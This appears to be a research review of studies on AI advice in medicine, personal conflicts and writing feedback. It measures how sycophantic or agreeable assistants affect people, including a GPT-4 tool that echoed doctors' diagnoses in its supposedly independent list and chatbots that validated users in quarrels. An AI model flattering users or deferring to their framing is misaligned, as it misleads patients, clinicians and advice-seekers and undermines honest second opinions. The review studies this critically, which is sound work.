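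The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one when talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care, working alone |
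|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using these models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If chatbot users named one a third of the time, the control group's rate would be about 47%. The chatbots made no detectable difference to whether people identified the right level of care. Only 43% of all answers to that question were right, and people in every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

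Information was lost at two points. On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time alone and 69% of the time in conversation, so they did not receive some of the information they needed. The larger loss came afterwards, between what the chatbot suggested and what the participant wrote down. The chatbots mentioned 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and participants listed 1.33, of which 39% were correct. Participants were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. The scoring somewhat exaggerates the gap between models and participants if the models gave longer lists, because an answer counted as correct when any one of its conditions matched.

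In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants supplied more later. The chatbot also caused some failures. When two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, it told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Deference to the user's framing may have been one cause, but the study didn't measure it. Several participants asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which limited what the chatbot was likely to say. A truthful "yes, possibly" can support the user's theory without mentioning a bleed. In two conversations, the chatbot focused on one term the user had mentioned, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other, although neither was central to the case. In both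 patterns the user's wording shaped the answer, but neither shows that the model abandoned a better answer to agree with the user.

The participants' choices about care are weak evidence against a large effect. If the chatbots had mostly endorsed people's complacency, their users should have underestimated the danger more than the control group did. Instead, users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 tended to choose slightly more urgent care, though the difference wasn't significant. But participants were reading about somebody else's symptoms, so they had no fear of hospital and no preferred explanation to defend. A real patient who badly wants to hear that it's only stress may press the chatbot harder for that answer.

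The study also gives a reason to distrust tests without human participants, which include most tests of sycophancy. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios from real people. All three models date from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but higher scores on medical exams would not by themselves show that they do.

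### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Doctors have the training to catch a chatbot's mistakes, and researchers have tested whether they do by planting errors in its advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In the experiment, 44 physicians in Pakistan received six written cases and optional recommendations from GPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

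| | Unaltered advice | Errors in half the cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Right leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Since only half the cases contained errors, the errors probably lowered the reasoning score in those cases by about 28 points, twice the average across all cases. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether doctors would have done better with no advice than with advice that was wrong half the time.

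Experience only partly protects doctors from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Correct suggestions presumably raised the higher figures, so these drops overstate the harm from wrong ones.

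Warnings about an AI's reliability can help physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians worked with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, half of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's usual benchmark accuracy and a coloured rating of each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

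Doctors may copy AI less in ordinary practice than in these experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) tested a chatbot used before specialist consultations and compared physicians' notes with and without it. A statistical classifier could barely tell the notes apart, and they did not differ significantly in any of five areas, including diagnosis and treatment. The paper calls this compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the AI's content. The similarity is weaker evidence about errors, because the notes could look alike overall even if doctors had copied a few bad suggestions.

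In the experiments with planted errors, researchers chose the AI's mistakes in advance, regardless of what the doctor thought. These experiments measure how readily doctors follow wrong advice, and the AI endorsed a doctor's view only by coincidence.

### When the AI has seen the doctor's diagnosis

The trial that comes closest to testing endorsement varied whether the doctor or the AI gave an opinion first. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) had 70 US physicians work through up to six written cases based on real patients, with a customised version of GPT-4. In the AI-first arm, doctors pasted in the case and could read the AI's five ranked diagnoses before answering. In the AI-second arm, they wrote down three diagnoses and their next steps using ordinary references, then pasted in the case with their answers. The model was instructed in its system prompt to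 analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's input, then to compare the two assessments and criticise both.

The doctor's opinion influenced the AI's supposedly independent list. The researcher running the sessions noticed in the transcripts that the two lists were often similar, so the team checked 58 cases, 29 from each arm. They compared the AI's lists in both arms with diagnoses from doctors in the AI-second arm who had worked on the same cases. The AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 3% of cases in the AI-first arm, where the model had seen no doctor's opinion, and in 48% in the AI-second arm. The AI also gave all the doctor's next steps in 24% of AI-first cases and 52% of AI-second cases.

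That is about 14 cases against one, and chance is a poor explanation for the gap, although the analysis was small and unplanned. The gap matters because doctors seek a second opinion to learn what they have missed. If three of the AI's five suggestions repeat the doctor's own ideas, only two can be new. The doctor may also take the overlap as confirmation. In the AI-second arm, 97% of doctors agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses.

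But overlap doesn't necessarily mean the AI endorsed an error. Many of the doctors' diagnoses were presumably reasonable, and a model can list a diagnosis fifth even if it rates it as unlikely. Everett and colleagues did not report how often the AI repeated a doctor's wrong diagnosis, or how high it ranked those diagnoses.

The effect on doctors' answers is also uncertain. Overall scores averaged 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the parts that would matter most to a patient, the final diagnosis and the next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). This result would occur if the AI echoed the doctors' views, but also if doctors relied more on an AI they had read before forming a view, because the AI alone scored at least as well as either group.

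Even an AI that leaned towards the doctor's view was useful. Doctors in the AI-second arm averaged 75% before consulting it and about 7 points more afterwards. Their marks for the final diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 cases and got worse in 12. Some of the gain may have come from reviewing the case again, because this compares the same doctors' answers before and after.

Telling the model to disregard a doctor's opinion it had already received did not work. The obvious remedy is to withhold the opinion until the model has produced its own list. A hospital could do this in software by running the case without the doctor's answers and adding them only for the comparison. The doctor would also have written down her answers before seeing the AI's, so each would form an opinion independently.

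None of the medical trials described above, including the one by Everett and colleagues, randomly assigned people to an agreeable or a candid assistant. Their results support the narrower claim that a doctor's stated opinion can change what the AI lists as its own view, and that wrong AI output can lower doctors' accuracy. An AI could therefore plausibly repeat a doctor's mistake back to her, and she could take this for independent support and be less likely to correct it. But none of the trials tracked a wrong diagnosis from the doctor to the AI and back into her final answer.

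### An assistant that interrupts

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses an AI tool meant to challenge clinicians' decisions. Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which a clinical officer named Njeri examined an infant and heard a whoosh through her stethoscope. She credits the tool with helping her recognise a possible heart defect that she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the defect. Clinical officers have three years of training and an internship, and they often see patients without a doctor to consult.

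The tool, AI Consult, runs GPT-4o in the background. Whenever the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the model reviews it and returns a colour. Green means no concerns. Yellow offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a warning that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she need not change her decision. The prompt defines when to use each colour and gives examples, so the tool is more like a candid assistant than one that challenges everything.

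*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial covering 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave the tool, AI Consult, to half the clinicians within each clinic. Independent physicians who didn't know about the tool then rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The reported figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from 57% to 49%.

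Those ratings have weaknesses. Physicians who rated the same record agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error. The raters also saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so part of the improvement may come from better record-keeping. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters.

An AI tool's objections help only if clinicians act on them. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left nearly as many red warnings unresolved as colleagues whose warnings the system recorded but never displayed. Treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning dropped to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those who couldn't see the warnings.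 Visits with the tool took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

Patients did not detectably benefit. About eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those seen with AI Consult said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others (*p* = 0.23). About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those whose clinician had prescribed inappropriate medication were less likely to do so (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

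A follow-up study by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. Its main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients whose officer had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 whose officer did not (2.0%).

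After adjustment, the result reversed, and the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). This is probably because each clinic's patients weren't evenly divided between the arms. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 of the 353 patients saw an officer who had the tool, but at Pipeline only 90 of 675 did. If some clinics have sicker patients, the raw totals partly reflect differences between clinics, which the adjustment is meant to remove. Neither the raw nor the adjusted result shows a reliable change in outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one extra failure per 1,000 patients, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one remains possible.

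The recorded decisions did improve again. When experts reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high if the clinician had the tool (1.28 to 2.36), and the increase was similar for the treatment plan. Better decisions may have had little room to improve outcomes within two weeks, since about 98% of patients in each arm had no treatment failure.

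Clinicians in this trial were more inclined to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. Reviewers judged the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of 1,000 red warnings, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers considered these decisions justified in only 28% of cases. Unlike in the earlier study, clinicians had no extra incentives to use the tool. The contrast with the planted-error experiments suggests that doctors may defer to a diagnosis they asked for but resist a warning about one they have already made.

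Penda's tool could also endorse errors, because it reviews a diagnosis that the clinician has already entered. In Korom and colleagues' study, raters found a diagnostic error in 21% of visits where the tool ultimately passed the diagnosis as green, compared with 46% where its final rating was red. The tool may have missed the errors in the green visits because the clinician's entry influenced its output, or because the model could not have detected them anyway. To find out, researchers would have to run the same visits through the model with the clinician's diagnosis removed.

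## Personal conflicts and everyday advice

No test can settle who was to blame for a quarrel, so researchers who study advice on personal conflicts mostly measure how people see the conflict and what they intend to do about it. The best-known are three experiments that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science*, with 2,405 participants in the US. Some participants got an AI reply that took their side, while others got one that said they were in the wrong.

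### Feeling right and making amends

In the first two experiments, people imagined themselves as the narrator of one of four quarrels taken from Reddit. In one, a man at a family Christmas tells his parents that his wife is six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, finds out and cries for the rest of the day. The agreeable reply said that sharing the news was natural and that he shouldn't feel guilty. The other reply called him inconsiderate and said he should have waited.

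Participants wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel and then rated, from 1 to 7, how right "their" behaviour had been. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better and change something about themselves. The average of those three ratings measures willingness to repair the relationship.

In the third experiment, people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own past with an AI, such as upsetting a partner by going to an ex's art show or leaving a sibling out of a party. The researchers turned away 881 of 1,713 recruits because none of the study's four kinds of conflict closely matched anything they had experienced. Neither assistant was allowed to suggest an apology or any other step unless the user asked about it. The effect on repair therefore probably came from the assistant's verdict on what the user had done rather than from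 advice about what to do next.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right, agreeable minus disapproving | Willingness to repair, agreeable minus disapproving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 points, about 62% | −1.34 points, about 28% |
| Imagined quarrel, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 points, about 43% | −1.04 points, about 21% |
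| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 points, about 25% | −0.49 points, about 10% |

These differences are all very unlikely to be due to chance. Their size is better measured in points than in percentages, which depend on how the scale is numbered. In the live chat, people's average rating for feeling in the right was about 4.2 with the disapproving assistant and 5.2 with the agreeable one. If the scale had run from 0 to 6, the same answers would have produced a 33% increase instead of 25%. The live results imply effects of roughly 0.6 standard deviations on feeling in the right and 0.25 on willingness to repair.

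People's intentions changed less than their opinions in all three experiments, which makes sense because someone can believe she did nothing wrong and still apologise to keep the peace. The closest measure of behaviour was the message participants wrote to the other person in the imagined quarrels. After disapproving replies, 75% of messages contained an apology or admission of fault, compared with 50% after agreeable ones. But participants were asked to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, so the messages partly restate the rating, and nobody had to send one to a real person.

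The live chat doesn't show whether anyone made amends either. At the end, the researchers told all participants that the AI's stance had been assigned and wasn't a real judgement. This was a sensible precaution, but it means that participants' later behaviour would have been a poor guide to the chat's effect.

Neither a friendlier tone nor the supposed source of the reply made a detectable difference to either outcome, although people trusted the same words more when they thought a person had written them. Agreement had larger effects on participants who considered the adviser objective. Cheng and colleagues conclude that perceived objectivity amplifies the harm, but participants formed that impression after reading the reply, so some may have considered the adviser objective because they were already persuaded.

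Warnings don't seem to help much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss the same kinds of conflict with the same agreeable assistant. Participants were randomly assigned to see no banner above the chat, one that only identified the chatbot as AI, one that warned it might validate users even when they were wrong, or one that also warned that this can harm relationships and well-being. The two explicit warnings reduced trust, but no banner detectably changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

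The strongest warning may still have a small benefit. It lowered participants' sense of being in the right by an estimated 0.09 SD, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 0.20 to an increase of 0.02. That interval includes a reduction of 0.15 SD, which the researchers had said in advance would be large enough to matter. But even a reduction of 0.20 SD would offset only about a third of the gap between the agreeable and disapproving assistants in the original live chat.

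### Three weeks of agreement

Friends and family can correct what a flattering assistant says if people still ask them. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether agreement from an AI changes how people approach conversations with those close to them. They first asked 228 people what support they would want when discussing a personal situation. People wanted understanding (by 0.77 SD) and encouragement (by 0.64 SD) much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued practical information from both about equally.

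An agreeable assistant provided the support that people mainly want from each other. Another 391 people discussed a situation of their own with an agreeable or a neutral assistant. They rated the agreeable one 0.54 SD higher on emotional support and 0.73 SD higher on recognising their strengths, but not detectably higher on information. In a further study of 592 people, those who had used the agreeable assistant felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough (0.26 SD). They also expected that it would take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (0.18 SD). People who feel this way might not talk to a friend who would have disagreed with them.

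The three-week trial tested whether such effects last. It randomly assigned 1,364 people to an agreeable, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no AI. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each, and the assistant kept no memory of earlier ones.

| Outcome | Agreeable compared with neutral assistant |
|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI as a source of advice | 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD) |
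| Satisfaction with real-world social contact | 5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7 (0.20 SD lower) |
| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable difference |
| Intellectual humility | No detectable difference (0.01 SD) |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No detectable difference (0.06 SD) |
| Intention to act on the assistant's advice | Stronger |

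Intellectual humility is the willingness to accept that one's views may be wrong, so it should have fallen if repeated flattery made people generally more self-righteous. With roughly 340 people in each arm, the trial could have missed a small change, but probably not one much larger than 0.15 SD.

Of the four primary outcomes, only the preference for human advice changed detectably. Satisfaction with social contact was an exploratory measure, but the researchers had preregistered it and the result survived a correction for multiple tests. People in the agreeable arm were less satisfied, though they saw others no less often. Ibrahim and colleagues link this to a smaller gap between how well people felt understood by others and by their AI. People in the neutral arm felt better understood by others by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points in the agreeable arm. The link is correlational,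 because the researchers didn't randomly assign how understood people felt.

The stronger intention to act is the result most relevant to decisions, because the conversations were about possibly unwise choices. The agreeable assistant's advice was also more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other two assistants' advice. If people followed it, some of them probably treated others worse than they would have with the neutral assistant. However, a stronger intention doesn't show that people acted or that the results were bad, and emotional well-being did not differ between the three assistants.

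The no-AI group completed only the surveys at the start and end of the trial, while the questions about seeking advice and social satisfaction came in surveys during the three weeks. The trial therefore shows that social satisfaction was lower with an agreeable assistant than with a neutral one, but not that it was lower than it would have been without AI.

### Whether the comparison explains the disagreement

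The fall in satisfaction led Ibrahim and colleagues to suspect that discussing a conflict with an agreeable assistant might make people think worse of the other person. They tested this in a separate preregistered study of 1,099 people, who each had one conversation with an agreeable or a neutral assistant. The agreeable assistant did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

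This is hard to reconcile with Cheng and colleagues' results, and the number of participants doesn't explain the discrepancy. A study with about 550 people in each arm would usually detect a difference of 0.17 SD, which is smaller than both effects in the live chat.

The studies' different comparison arms are a more likely explanation. Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeable assistant with one instructed to treat the user's actions as morally unacceptable, whereas the comparison assistant in the blame study was neutral. The one-point gap in the live chat could come from agreement, disapproval or both, and the blame study suggests that disapproval caused most of it. If so, people who had no chat would have rated themselves close to 5.2, the average in the agreeable arm.

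One result from the three-week trial, which compared agreeable, neutral and challenging assistants, also suggests this. People with the agreeable assistant felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not detectably more certain than people with the neutral one. Without the neutral assistant, the trial would have seemed to show that agreement makes people more certain, when the difference may have come mostly from the challenging assistant making people less certain.

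The comparison arms also allow a less reassuring explanation of the results. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral arm because people often took neutral replies as approval. If so, a neutral assistant might make people feel almost as justified as an agreeable one does, and the two would produce similar results even if both left people more self-righteous than no conversation at all. The studies can't rule this out because none of them measured how right people felt about a conflict when they had no AI to consult.

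Experiments that compare more than two levels of agreement would help. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, wrote replies to work and personal conflicts at five levels: critical, neutral, mildly affirming, sycophantic and effusive. About 1,000 people rated the replies as more sycophantic at each successive level, as intended. On this scale, Cheng and colleagues' disapproving assistant would be critical and Ibrahim and colleagues' assistant neutral. Yu and Rau measured impressions of the AI, not judgements about the conflict, so their results don't show at which level people start to feel more in the right.

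The studies also measured different outcomes, which weakens any explanation based only on the comparison arms. Cheng and colleagues asked people about their own behaviour, while the blame study asked about the other person. The woman who went to her ex's art show could decide that she did nothing wrong without blaming her partner for being hurt. In the study of 391 people, the agreeable assistant still gave users 0.39 SD more confidence and clarity about what to do next than the neutral one did.

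The blame result counts against one proposed mechanism. In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues found that the agreeable assistant mentioned the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the disapproving one, and suggested that this focuses users' attention on themselves. But the agreeable assistant in the blame study did not reduce perspective-taking compared with the neutral one. Perhaps the disapproving assistant made people think about the other person more than they otherwise would have.

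The different comparison arms probably explain much of the disagreement, but only an experiment that asked Cheng and colleagues' questions in all four of Ibrahim and colleagues' arms could confirm this. The existing evidence shows that people feel more justified after an AI takes their side than after it tells them they were wrong, but not that they feel more justified than they would have with no AI.

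### Acting on the advice

An assistant's opinion about a conflict matters more if people act on it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a trial at the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 people, chosen to be representative of the UK population. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later to answer questions about what they had done.

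Among those who had discussed a personal issue, 75.6% said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also received some suggestions. Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% reported following the advice, and people were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice. Those who said right after the chat that they intended to follow the advice were much more likely to report later that they had. This is some reason to take the stated intentions in the other studies seriously, although both the intentions and the later behavior were self-reported.

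People can follow advice that didn't change their decision. If a man has already decided to leave his job and the assistant tells him to leave, he will truthfully report that he followed its advice. An agreeable assistant could score very well on this measure by recommending what people already planned to do. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because people were somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them.

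The advice did not make people feel better in the longer run. Immediately after the chat, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported larger gains in well-being than people who didn't, but this was equally true of the hobby group. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated, or more inclined to give the answers they think researchers want.

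Luettgau and colleagues varied how cautious, practical and personalised the advice was, but not how agreeable it was. Only personalisation detectably raised the rate at which people followed the advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%. When the researchers scored the conversations for sycophancy afterwards, the overall score was unrelated to whether people followed the advice. An exploratory breakdown of the score did link flattery and validation-seeking to following the advice more often. But people who seek validation might differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that flattery persuaded anyone.

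People in the trial often said they had acted on personal advice from an ordinary chatbot. The trial had no group without AI, and it didn't measure whether the actions were wise. The researchers also filtered out potentially harmful replies, although these would have made up only 0.09% of the total.

### Judging a decision that has no correct answer

Anyone can check the answer in Conlon and Schwardmann's tax task with a calculator. For the imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues relied instead on the verdict of Reddit readers, taken from the most popular comment on each post. They also picked quarrels in which GPT-4o had disagreed with that verdict, so these may be more debatable than most. In one, a wealthy relative gives a 14-year-old girl a Cartier ring and a designer handbag for Christmas, and the girl's mother is upset at being outdone. Someone who sides with the giver disagrees with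 the Reddit verdict, but it's hard to call that a mistake.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a related objection in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*. Meng accepts that the experiments show agreeable replies changing people's judgements and intentions. But popular comments and expert answers may poorly represent how people respond to each other in real life, where they also flatter each other, according to passages quoted in Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026). Meng adds that a less sycophantic AI might also seem less empathic, so fewer people would want to use it.

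Cheng and colleagues replied, in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, that the right human baseline depends on the AI's role. People use AI as an adviser, a neutral outside opinion, an editor and an assistant. These roles call for different amounts of agreement, and users often expect one system to fill several of them. Cheng and colleagues chose judges with no stake in the conflict because many users see AI as a neutral outsider, and they got similar results with paid online workers as judges. They consider it an open question whether close friends would agree with people more or less than those strangers did.

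Meng's point about baselines mainly concerns how sycophantic AI is compared with people. It doesn't undermine the measured effects of agreeable replies, but it bears more on whether those effects are harmful. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), which trains models to be less sycophantic using similar posts, notes that Reddit users don't represent all cultures and leaves open whose judgements an assistant should match.

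The conflicts discussed in the live chats were deliberately ambiguous, and no outsider judged who was at fault, so some participants presumably had nothing to apologise for. For them, being less willing to apologise or change themselves may have been an improvement. The disapproving assistant, which condemned everyone, must have misled some of them into feeling guilty.

Researchers could judge a decision by what happens later, asking after six months whether the two people are still on good terms and whether either regrets what they did. But some friendships are better ended, and a person may never regret a bad decision if an agreeable assistant has persuaded her that she was right. A panel that heard both sides would not have to rely on her regret, though it would still apply its own moral views.

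Another approach doesn't require anyone to know who was right. Suppose researchers recruit both people in a quarrel and ask each what share of the blame is their own. If *a* and *b* are the two answers, and the true shares add up to 100%, then the two people's errors must total at least

|100% − *a* − *b*|.

If each person accepts 40% of the blame, their answers add up to 80%, so their errors total at least 20 points, whoever was more at fault. If agreeable assistants lead each to accept only 30%, the minimum rises to 40 points. The test also detects needless guilt. If disapproving assistants lead each person to accept 65%, the answers add up to 130% and the errors total at least 30 points.

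The test can't show which of the two people is mistaken, and it misses errors that cancel out. Two people who each accept half the blame would pass it even if one of them was entirely at fault. It also assumes that blame can be divided into shares, which isn't true of some quarrels. Still, it could show that one kind of assistant makes people's judgements worse on average. Cheng and colleagues' live-chat study couldn't show this because it included only one side of each conflict.

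## Writing and feedback on drafts

The effect of advice is easier to judge for a cover letter than for a quarrel, because readers can compare two versions of the letter and say which is better. The writer has to decide what to change and when to stop, and an agreeable assistant could mislead her on both. She will probably keep a dull opening if the assistant praises it, and she may stop while the letter still has faults if the assistant says it is ready to send. Criticism has risks too, because she may rewrite sentences that were fine or get discouraged and give up.

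Feedback improves a draft only if it points out real faults, the writer acts on it, and the changes work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a writer's letter has ten faults. A candid assistant points out eight, and she fixes four. An agreeable assistant points out four, but she is more willing to act on its comments and fixes three. She fixes one more fault with the candid assistant, but that advantage disappears if its criticism also leads her to spoil a good sentence. Researchers therefore can't tell which assistant produces better writing by measuring how much people revise.

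### Longer emails with similar scores

Naveed and Fain ran the most direct test of agreeable feedback on writing, an online experiment with 198 people in the US. Each participant wrote two emails based on practice material for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. One told a shop that it had sent cheaper headphones than the writer ordered, and the other complained to a property manager about noisy neighbours. Participants wrote a first draft alone, then revised it themselves using at least two rounds of feedback from a randomly assigned assistant. The assistants could point out problems and suggest short phrases, but could not rewrite the email.

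| Assistant | Words added | Gain in score (0–5 scale) | Adjusted final score compared with the default assistant (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 14.7 | +0.34 | +0.03 (−0.13 to +0.18) |
| Default | 8.9 | +0.29 | |
| Mildly agreeable | 6.7 | +0.32 | +0.04 (−0.12 to +0.20) |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.8 | +0.24 | +0.04 (−0.11 to +0.19) |

People added 7.96 more words with the candid assistant than with the mildly agreeable one (95% interval 2.83 to 13.73). But the four groups did not differ detectably on a broader measure of how much of the text they changed, or in the quality of their final emails (*p* = 0.959).

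The last column adjusts for the quality of the first drafts. Before this adjustment, the candid group's score rose by 0.10 points more than the strongly agreeable group's. The adjustment removes this difference, so the candid group must have started with slightly weaker drafts, which had more room to improve.

The intervals are wide relative to the average gain, which was 0.30 points on a five-point scale. The data are compatible with the candid assistant adding another 0.18 points to the default assistant's gain of 0.29, an increase of about 60%. Nobody revised without AI, so some of the gain in every group may come from rereading the email.

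A language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, graded each email using the official TOEFL descriptions of each score, with half-points added. It had no information about which assistant the writer had used or whether the draft was the first or the last. Naveed and Fain instructed it not to reward length alone, but they did not check its scores against human graders.

The task was also easy for these participants. About 64% rated their English writing as advanced, and most gave English as their language. When a competent writer drafts a complaint about the wrong headphones, the draft has few serious faults that a candid assistant would catch or an agreeable one would overlook. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that the task's ease may have hidden differences in quality.

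The four assistants probably also differed less in how they criticised drafts than their labels suggest, because all received the same extra instruction to identify problems with clarity, organisation, grammar and tone. Even the strongly agreeable assistant received it, although its other instructions told it never to say the user was wrong.

In a separate test without participants, Naveed and Fain compared the feedback each assistant gave on poems, arguments and mathematical work when it was told that the user had written them and when it was not. When the tone differed, the candid assistant was more positive when told the work was the user's in 64% of cases, and the other three in about 80%. The writing experiment may therefore have compared one fairly candid assistant with three similarly lenient ones.

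### Praise, scores and the decision to stop

*Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (Yang, Uhde and colleagues, 2025) reports another experiment, which varied whether praise accompanied harsh criticism. The 137 participants each wrote a 250-word cover letter for a social media job and returned a few days later to revise it. Everyone received harsh criticism written by GPT-4. About half also got a short AI summary that recast the criticism positively, for example by calling one letter "a promising foundation". Everyone also saw a randomly assigned score of either 2 or 4 out of 5.

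People who got the positive summary rated the criticism as fairer, at 6.17 out of 7 compared with 5.45 among those who didn't. They also rated the effort and quality of their own revisions higher, at 5.62 compared with 5.15. But two raters who didn't know the purpose of the study scored the letters from 4 to 20 on grammar, basic information, skills and qualifications, and found no detectable difference. The averages were about 13.3 with the summary and 13.1 without it.

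The low score made people revise more. The final letters had an average similarity to the first drafts of 0.81 after a low score and 0.87 after a high one, on a scale where 1 means that two texts use the same words in the same proportions. The letters of people with low scores were only about 0.4 points better, which could easily be chance. Because the scores were random, they gave writers no information about what to fix.

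An assistant that calls every draft excellent might have the opposite effect and make people stop too soon. The experiment was not well suited to testing this because everyone had to lengthen their letter to at least 280 words, so nobody could leave it unchanged. Also, 29% of participants said they had used generative AI for the writing, which may have made the letters more alike. The study was also small. Given the group sizes and the spread of scores, the positive summary could have raised or lowered quality by about a point, or a third of a standard deviation.

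Even the effect of getting any AI feedback can be smaller than that. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reports a randomized trial with 459 upper secondary students learning English. AI feedback improved their revised essays by 0.19 SD compared with no feedback, according to a scoring program trained on experts' ratings. The difference between kind and harsh AI feedback is probably smaller still, so experiments with 137 or 198 people could easily miss it.

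A university trial offers weaker evidence on praise and criticism, but it involved essays that students were writing anyway. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports on 354 students in an introductory economics course. Teaching assistants commented on the first drafts, either alone or with AI suggestions that they could adopt, edit or ignore. The two groups of students swapped conditions for the second essay.

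After adjustment for the first drafts, the final drafts scored about 5 percentage points higher when the teaching assistants had AI suggestions. The paper reports an effect size of 0.50, although 5 points is only about 0.3 of the usual spread in final scores. The teaching assistants also wrote much more with the suggestions, 286 words per essay compared with 157, so students may have benefited simply from getting more feedback.

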